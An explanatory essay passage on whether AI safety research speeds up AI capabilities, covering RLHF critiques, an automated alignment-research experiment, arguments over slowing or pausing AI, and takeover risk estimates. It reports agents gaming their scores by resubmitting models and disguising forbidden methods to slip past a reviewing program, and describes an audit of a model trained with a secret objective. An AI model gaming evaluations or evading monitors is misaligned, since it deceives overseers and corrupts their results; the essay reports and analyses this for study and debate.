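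Christiano thinks the stronger case for harm is that people worried about safety helped to train large language models. He may be right, but that work can't be completely separated from RLHF research, because the RLHF team wanted strong language models to work on and built some of the tools for training them.

### Making AI fit to sell

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen admires Christiano's honesty but thinks Christiano has only partly faced up to the effects of his work. Nielsen calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he writes, newspapers would still be giving AI a minor mention on page 19. He compares alignment to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Without that mechanism, he argues, there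 would be no nuclear threat, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

The example of Tay probably exaggerates how much depended on alignment researchers. In 2022 image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney were already getting press coverage, and programmers were paying for an AI coding assistant, all without RLHF. Companies also had good reason to stop their chatbots from insulting people. But Nielsen's general point doesn't depend on ChatGPT. If customers want a system that does what they ask, any research that achieves this makes the system more valuable.

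He describes a dilemma in which practical alignment work may be the only way to make AI safe, yet also brings dangerous AI closer. He doesn't conclude that everyone should stop. In a later talk he went further and argued that the basic danger is the power AI gives people, whether or not it escapes their control. An AI that obeys its user perfectly could help a member of a doomsday cult design a virus. Developers can train it to refuse, but others can remove this training cheaply or build a model without it. Alignment would then bring this power sooner without protecting the world from it.

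One reader replied that people might align AI to principles such as never developing technology that human institutions can't manage. Another noted that AI could take over without any new weapon if people had put it in charge of enough robots and infrastructure, so control still matters. Both gave good reasons to want alignment, but neither disputed that it speeds AI up.

Christiano has a different objection to holding such research back, which he compares to opposing improvements to the tax system so that taxes stay painful and people resist new ones. This might keep taxes down, but it would make every existing tax worse. Similarly, a world that avoided RLHF would have less pleasant AI systems and perhaps only slightly fewer of them.

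### The doomed rock climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make the more radical argument that safety work could be harmful even if it had no effect on the pace of AI. They imagine a rock climber who is four feet up, certain to fall, and asking for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her means she will likely die instead of breaking a few bones.

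They apply this to AI with four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

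The argument implies that we shouldn't make AI safer. It doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a door, because these measures don't make instruments or burglars more dangerous over time.

A simple example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose AI passes through three levels of power, and the first failure ends AI development. A failure would kill 10,000 people at the first level, a million at the second and 100 million at the third. The table gives the expected deaths for different chances of failure at each level. In the last column, AI that reaches the third level is certain to fail there.

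| Chance of failure at each level | Deaths if AI may never fail | Deaths if failure is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.8 million | 25.3 million |
| 30% | 14.9 million | 49.2 million |
| 10% | 8.2 million | 81.1 million |
| 1% | 1.0 million | 98.0 million |

The philosophers say that if failure is certain, every improvement in safety makes things worse. If failure isn't certain, a small improvement can do harm, but a large one does a great deal of good. The worst policy in this example is to make AI just safe enough to survive its early stages.

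Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the optimists' hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, so that AI never fails. First, safety depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, which limits how reliable it can be. Second, each step towards near-perfect safety is harder than the last because it requires more precision, whereas causing damage doesn't require that precision. Third, even if AI helped to defend people as fast as it became more dangerous, chance would sometimes put the danger ahead, and the longer this took to happen, the more powerful the AI would be.

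Others hope to limit the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. The philosophers accept that some protections do this, such as handles in the rock that make a fall less likely and less severe. But they think most ways of limiting the damage have the same weaknesses as safety measures. Undoing harm is also usually harder than preventing it, and some harm, such as death, can't be undone.

Other replies concern what happens after the first failure. One is that a worse accident might teach people more. The philosophers answer that the same reasoning would apply to the next round of development, so safety would make the next accident worse too. Another reply is that AI might do enough good to outweigh a final catastrophe. The philosophers consider relying on this a reckless gamble.

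The most persuasive reply uses the philosophers' own example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city. If the village is saved, the first attack will be the bigger one on the town, but saving the village is obviously right. The philosophers agree, but answer that AI may be different, because a small disaster might lead people to prevent the large one, and safety might bring the large one closer by attracting investment.

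This answer makes the argument depend on a prediction about politics. The climber stops climbing when she falls, but an AI industry that caused a disaster might carry on, in which case the early disaster would only add to the later one. One reader of *AI Safety* also objected that it overlooks the measure many safety advocates most want, which is to pause AI development. A pause would keep the climber near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues published the argument in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025 as a puzzle about which premise to give up. The first premise seems the easiest to reject, since nobody can be certain that AI will fail, but anyone who rejects it for this reason still needs safety measures good enough to get past the middle of the table.

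### AI agents as alignment researchers

RLHF took several years to go from teaching a robot to backflip to being used in a product. AI systems can now do some alignment research much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), making claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying harmful requests.

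Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on several tests, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for perfect behaviour. It multiplied the scores, so a method that brought no improvement on even one test scored 0 overall. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents shared what they had learned and tried again for up to 48 hours.

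The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, for up to eight hours, to suggest ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. A team of five agents cost roughly $130 for that time, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the cost of the chips used for training.

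Chen and colleagues say the comparison between the humans and the agents isn't direct. The humans had one attempt each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150, so some of its lead was luck. But the agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests they didn't need much guidance on problems of this kind.

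In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours, the early Opus model scored 65% on a test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet needed only about 2,400 training examples, while published projects have used hundreds of thousands or more.

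If these results hold up for other faults, alignment will become much cheaper. That would be good for safety, but it would also make new models somewhat cheaper and faster to release. Customers complain about several of the ten faults, such as unsupported claims.

The agents' skills are also hard to confine to safety work. An agent that can read papers, invent a training method and learn from its scores could use the same skills to make a model better at programming. This experiment used its tests of general ability only to disqualify bad methods. If developers told the agents to raise those scores instead, the agents would be doing capabilities research with much the same setup.

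Anthropic already uses its models for both safety and capabilities research. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, was leading about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that handing over AI development in this way is speeding up its work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considers its research significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast.

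One of Anthropic's internal tests compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Every kind of research needs this skill, so a model that gets better at it will presumably be more useful to both safety and capabilities teams.

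A lab can still give its safety teams more of the agents' time, but the agents may help those teams less than they help capabilities teams. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities because researchers can check capabilities more easily. Some dangerous behaviour might appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers can't build tests for faults they haven't thought of. Suppose AI made capabilities research three times as fast and alignment research twice as fast. Six years of work in each field would then take two years for capabilities and three for alignment, so alignment would fall a year behind even though it had sped up.

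The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden method to get it past the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that agents that pursue high scores more persistently might be harder to catch.

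### What an alignment researcher at Anthropic replies

Sam Marks of Anthropic accepts much of the critics' description. In his reply to Ngo, he says it is basically inevitable that progress in alignment will help companies sell AI, and so speed up capabilities. He therefore thinks pointing this out is "far from decisive", and that critics also need to show that the research did too little good to make up for the speedup.

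Marks suggests several ways today's AI could have been worse. Models might not write out their reasoning in words people can read. They might be good at making money but useless for investigating how other AI systems behave. They might also be able to do far more damage than they do, but mostly refrain. Marks thinks that building AI from language models, which alignment researchers encouraged, probably helped with all of these. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than people expected, but he thinks most of this was luck.

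Marks also defends starting with RLHF, because if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debating helped or the model was just benefiting from human judgements. He doesn't think safety researchers can avoid every question about capabilities, because safety and capabilities overlap so much that trying to would lead to bad science. Ngo doesn't want to ban such questions either, but he would like researchers to spend more time explaining surprising behaviour and less time asking whether a method works in the short term.

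Marks's main hope is that each generation of AI will help make the next one safe. This requires that no generation takes over or sabotages the research, and that each is good enough at the research to be useful. Under this plan, even a small improvement in today's models is valuable, because they will help train their successors. The work by Chen and colleagues is an early version of this plan.

The plan has to succeed with every generation. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing safely to the next, the chance of getting through ten generations would be about 60%. Raising each chance to 99% would increase this to about 90%, which shows why Marks cares about small gains. But the same research could make the generations arrive faster, which would leave less time to check each one. Ngo adds that "safe" may mean something quite different for a future system than for a present one, so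 success with early generations may not be good evidence about later ones.

Ngo compares the situation to the years before the First World War, when each country had sensible-sounding reasons to arm itself. Marks thinks this comparison counts mainly against people who want to help one company win. He compares some safety researchers to medics in a war they would like to stop. He also compares them, less flatteringly, to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing this will make their army more effective. RLHF resembles the engineers' work more than the medics', because it improved the product itself.

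### Interpretability as a possible exception

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it reaches its answers, may be closer to the medics' work, because understanding a model better doesn't automatically make it better at anything. Ngo, who criticises much alignment research, praises the early interpretability work of Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

Safety research has had some success in detecting hidden faults. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only talk to the model failed. Sceptics replied that searching the training data might have been enough to find the objective, and that a fault planted on purpose may be easier to find than a natural one.

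Even this research has contributed something to capabilities. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. Later that year, a group at Stanford used tests based on this discovery to design H3, a new type of language model meant to handle long texts more efficiently. H3 probably did little to speed up AI, since the leading labs kept using the older design, but the Anthropic researchers could hardly have predicted who would use their work.

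Interpretability therefore seems to accelerate AI much less than RLHF did, though partly because it has been less useful so far. Marks says many people in the field worry about shoddy work and illusory progress, and he recommends using practical applications to tell which discoveries are real. If researchers follow this advice and learn to find the exact cause of a fault inside a model, companies will want to use the same technique to repair their products.

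## Whether AI can be slowed or steered

If most useful safety research also brings more capable AI closer, people who fear AI might do better to slow it down or steer it directly. The critics expect few to manage this, because restraint, unlike acceleration, needs other people's agreement. Grace agrees that slowing AI down would be hard, but she thinks her colleagues ruled it out before examining it. In her essay, she goes through the reasons they gave her.

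### Technologies that people held back

Some of them thought that the world eventually develops every valuable technology, so trying to stop one would be futile and extreme. Grace responds by listing technologies that she guesses would be valuable, but that people have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes fracking, geoengineering and new recreational drugs, as well as three cases in which very different people held the technology back.

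A regulator held back vaccines against strep A, the bacterium that causes strep throat. In the 1960s, a few children in a small American trial developed rheumatic fever after receiving an experimental vaccine. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. That is about 15 million deaths in 30 years. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have prevented, and researchers were still trying to make one long after the ban ended. The FDA had authority only in the United States, but no other country produced a vaccine during the ban.

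Scientists restrained their own work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked others to stop certain experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes. About seven months later, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with guidelines that still prohibited some experiments. The US government then made similar rules a condition of its funding. The burden seems to have been small, mostly some delay and extra laboratory precautions. By 1978 researchers had engineered bacteria to produce human insulin.

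National laws and widespread moral disapproval were the main restraints on the genetic modification of human embryos. Grace finds this case notable because countries have barely pursued the technology, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did announce in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The harm from this restraint is hard to estimate. Some families may have missed a way to avoid passing on a serious disease, but many of them could already screen embryos.

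These cases show that people sometimes hold back a valuable technology, but they are weaker evidence that AI can be held back. Vaccine makers needed the FDA's permission for each trial, whereas AI companies mostly don't need permission to train a model. The DNA researchers were a small group who depended on public money, and no large industry was earning billions from edited embryos. Grace also picked examples of restraint, so her list can't show how often attempts at restraint fail.

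She also argues that financial incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If penicillin could be delayed for 11 years without anybody opposing it, modest obstacles might delay AI as well. This argument is weaker for AI in 2026 than it was in 2015, when few companies wanted to pay for AI.

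Slowing a technology may be easier than steering it. Grace points out that regulators who want to speed up one particular thing have to understand it, while badly informed regulators slow things down every day without meaning to. A clumsy rule could therefore delay AI, though it might not make AI safer.

People can also arrange to get credit for restraint. When the physicist Leo Szilard and others tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s, some scientists sent papers to journals to establish that they had made a discovery first, then asked the journals to delay publication indefinitely. Szilard suggested giving money to scientists who kept quiet, to make up for the credit they would lose in the short term. Either approach might have helped the research group in Prague that kept its ideas about language models to itself in 2023.

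### When it makes sense to race

Many people who dismissed slowing down were imagining an arms race, in which each side has to build because the other will. Grace uses a simple game to work out when that reasoning holds. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one. If only one player builds, that player takes everything the other has. But if either player builds, there is a probability p that both lose everything.

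If the rival holds back, holding back too is worth 0, and building is worth

−1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p

If the rival builds, building as well is worth −1 − 10p. Holding back is worth −10, because the player loses everything either to the AI or to the rival. Grace gives the results when p is 0, 50% and 100%, and the same payoffs give the thresholds in between:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice if the rival builds | Best choice if the rival holds back |
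|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold back |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

In the middle range, each player does best by doing whatever the other does. Players who trust each other will both hold back, but players who don't will both build, even though they would both be better off holding back. If each player could reliably check on the other, the race could therefore stop without any change in what either player wants.

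The numbers are invented, and Grace warns that the real thresholds would be different. For instance, the game treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, a player should start a race only when the risk is below about 8%.

The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, so joining a race looks sensible at any risk of extinction up to 90%, however bad extinction is. But if the risk is already 50%, extinction is ten times worse than defeat, and joining would add more than four percentage points to the risk, the player should stay out. Altman faced this kind of choice in 2015, when he proposed competing with Google.

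Grace also built a more detailed model, in which half of each side's safety work benefits the other side too. In one example, the rival spends nothing on safety, and AI that nobody has aligned has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The best choice in the model is still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, though many people would expect it to be racing. The rival would benefit from some of that safety work, which would make its victory less dangerous than winning the race with no safety work at all. Grace doubts that the model is very good, but thinks it is better than the intuition that one obviously has to race.

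### What a slowdown could make worse

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had two general objections to strategies for slowing AI down. He thought they would create overhangs in computing power and algorithms, making it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later. He also thought they would mostly penalise careful companies. For example, if the public demanded limits on companies building AGI, the limits might bind those with AGI safety teams but miss those that dismissed talk of AGI and said they were just making powerful tools. His personal reason for not pursuing such strategies was that he had limited time and thought it better spent on alignment techniques.

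The size of the overhang would depend on what governments restrict. If they stop large training runs while factories keep making chips, idle chips will pile up. If they restrict the chips themselves, chips won't pile up, but researchers could still find better algorithms, which are much harder to control. Even if chips pile up, the rough estimate for a later start to language models suggests they would cancel out only a small part of the delay.

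Shah's other objection applies best to voluntary measures, such as the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026. The order asks AI companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). A careful company is more likely to agree to this than one that sees no danger. A law covering every developer above some level of computing power and spending, like the one Anthropic proposed that month, would apply whether or not a company called its product AGI, but it wouldn't bind companies in other countries.

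Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, predicted that campaigns for regulation would fail, because everyone likes the jobs and cures that research brings, and would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replied that the researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that in a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would do so was 5–10%. Events have partly supported her, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for binding safety rules, though not for an immediate slowdown.

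### What governments did once they took AI seriously

Landau-Taylor thinks such campaigns will backfire in a different way, by leading the US government to fund AI for military use instead of regulating it to a halt. In January 2025, he predicted that the same researchers would do the same work, but for military laboratories and while mouthing "platitudes about 'safety'".

He was right that Washington wouldn't stop AI. The White House website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" and puts faster innovation first among its policy aims. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The next month he signed an order against state laws that he considered obstacles to a national AI policy.

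However, the government has not taken over frontier research. Private companies still build the leading models, mostly with their own and their investors' money. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The "super intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred name for AI.

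National security has nevertheless become more prominent. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the force's task includes reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". A government this divided may not follow any single plan, military or otherwise.

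Landau-Taylor also predicts that people who warn about AI will cause the government race. But the White House's stated reasons are economic and military advantage, and officials could have come to want these because of ChatGPT or the companies' lobbyists. The June order is also some evidence against his forecast. Officials who had come to believe AI was powerful responded partly by asking to test it before release, which is a weak form of steering.

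American politicians have also begun to discuss the danger itself. By mid-2026, 39 members of Congress, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of human control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. The campaigner who reported this count says it doubles about every five and a half months, but that can't have been true for the whole period. At that rate, a single member in early 2023 would have become about 175 by mid-2026. The 39 make up about 7% of Congress, and a member who discusses the danger may still vote against any limit on AI.

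A campaign for restraint can start with one person, just as a lab can. In Canada, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded members of several parties to speak publicly about the danger, which led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Turning political attention into law takes longer. The White House's AI plan, for example, mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA so that people can't easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus, but in mid-2026 the United States still didn't require companies to screen orders.

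### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Much of the case against slowing down depends on the belief that China would never cooperate. Grace thought people had hardly tested this belief. She argued that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

The US and Chinese governments have at least started talking about AI. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned September meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. During President Xi's visit to Washington that September, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree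 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for them to use the channel.

The White House said both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) confirms the talks and the channel but uses the term "AI" throughout. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

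Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted a human being involved before any major military operation. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

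The agreement covers how armies use AI, so even if both sides keep to it, companies can still build AI as fast as they like. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two rivals could therefore agree, at least in words, on a way to steer AI without either giving up its competitive position.

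Meanwhile the United States has been trying to slow China down without its consent. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Grace lists restricting computing power among the ways to slow AI, and these controls show that a single powerful government can impose restraint on others. But they may also encourage a rival to become independent of American chips. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying China has ordered few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

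### An option to pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development. It wanted society and alignment research to have time to keep up, especially if AI systems began to design their own successors. The statement was notable because it came from a leading developer, and people in the field had once hardly discussed the idea.

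A coordinated pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop at the same time, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would end it, and who would decide. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause too if these conditions were met. It thought that a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which lab was in front.

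Anthropic considers verification harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Companies can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, the chips have many ordinary uses, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Governments have verified arms treaties before, but Anthropic believes that building the necessary equipment and trust took decades, and that there is less time now.

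This may overestimate the time needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, although it gained its main inspection powers later. The largest training runs also need huge data centres, which are difficult to hide from satellites. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips inside were doing, and their job would get harder if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models in smaller buildings.

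The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the proposal's premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted Anthropic's statement with one from the day before, in which OpenAI said that democratic governments should decide the rules and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide how fast AI develops. OpenAI's position allows for a slowdown, but until governments decide, each company keeps choosing its own pace.

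Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems, has tried to estimate how much difference political will could make. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort, from Plan A to Plan E. Plan A is a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. In Plan D, which is roughly today's world, perhaps ten people in each company try to put safety measures in place. In Plan E, hardly anybody makes an effort. He estimated the chance that AI takes over at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D, and 75% under Plan E.

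These are one researcher's judgements, and he has since changed them. By mid-2026 he still put Plan D at about 45% but had raised Plan A to about 19%, because so much would depend on how well governments carried it out. This reduced the benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A from 38 percentage points to 26.

If Greenblatt's figure for Plan E still stands, the step from almost no effort to ten people per company is worth 30 points, more than the step from there to an international agreement. That supports the argument for working inside the labs. It also helps to explain why, in 2025, he thought that most effort should go into the more modest Plans C and D. Even if a slowdown would be very valuable, working towards one could be a poor use of a person's time if they have little chance of bringing it about.

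### Speeding up protection instead

Differential development means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It offers a way to influence AI without waiting for a treaty. Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, arguing that even if people can't stop a technology permanently, they can affect the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a vaccine that is ready before a dangerous virus appears is much more useful than one that comes a year later.

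Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave his own version in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralised" and "democratic". He wanted people to build things that make attacks harder, such as cleaner indoor air to limit epidemics, software that is harder to hack, and tools that help the public spot false claims. He emphasised building more than Bostrom did and worried more about giving a central authority the power to decide what is dangerous.

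The critics' argument applies only partly to protective technology, which can be as easy to start on as a more capable model. One person can design an air filter without anyone's consent and sell it to customers who don't care about AI. The politician's syllogism would have done little harm if everyone who felt they had to do something about AI had built air filters.

It is hard to know which work is protective. The researchers who developed RLHF thought they were working on safety, and their method helped to sell chatbots. In computer security, the same skill can serve attackers and defenders. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of a project to protect important systems. Programmers couldn't repair them as fast as the model found them. Until programmers catch up, an attacker with a similar model could look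 for the same flaws, so the most useful protective work may now be speeding up repairs.

Besides protection, Buterin suggested in January 2025, as a last resort, building AI chips that would run only with weekly approval from several international bodies. Governments could then cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Each approval would cover all such chips or none, so careful and careless companies would have to stop together, which would meet one of Shah's objections. But governments and chipmakers would have to agree on the design before an emergency, and older chips would keep running.

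People who accept differential development still disagree about whether it can ever justify speeding up AI itself. The LessWrong post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that it can't. A reply, *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, warns that holding back isn't automatically safe. Prohibition in the United States enriched organised crime, and putting out every small forest fire leaves more fuel for a huge one.

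The reply compares the problem to a game in which a player must get a heavy pendulum to a button high on one wall. The player can't push it straight there and has to swing it back and forth, each time a little closer to a dangerous button on the opposite wall. The reply argues that, similarly, releasing weak AI can push society to prepare for strong AI. Its main example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anybody could download, which posed little danger but made people take the problem of faked pictures seriously. The reply also suggests giving language models to security testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission.

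One commenter objected to the pendulum argument on the grounds that nobody knows where the dangerous button is, and that people would have to be able to stop quickly once they came near it. The reply's writer answered that people can choose what to accelerate, and doubted that Stable Diffusion had brought AGI noticeably closer. That is a reasonable defence of releasing an image generator, but it wouldn't cover GPT-3 or ChatGPT, which alerted the public to AI and also persuaded investors to fund much stronger systems. The pendulum argument therefore works best for products that alarm people more than they attract investment.

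### Taking the hacking lessons out of Kimi

A developer can also try to steer a model by controlling what it learns. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

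Moonshot didn't need a treaty or a rival's consent to do this, so steering doesn't always require agreement. The change also had a real effect, since the model's failures on the test doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

However, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next without the removal, which reduced that increase by only about a sixth. A model that is good at programming and solving problems can presumably work out a good deal about hacking without being taught it. To keep hacking ability at its old level, Moonshot might have had to give up much of what made the new model worth selling.

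One test can't show how much the change hindered real attackers. Moonshot also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so other people can train it further and may be able to restore some of what the company removed. It is also unclear whether Moonshot would have removed the material if customers had noticed the loss. Someone worried only about hackers would still have preferred that Moonshot keep selling the old model.
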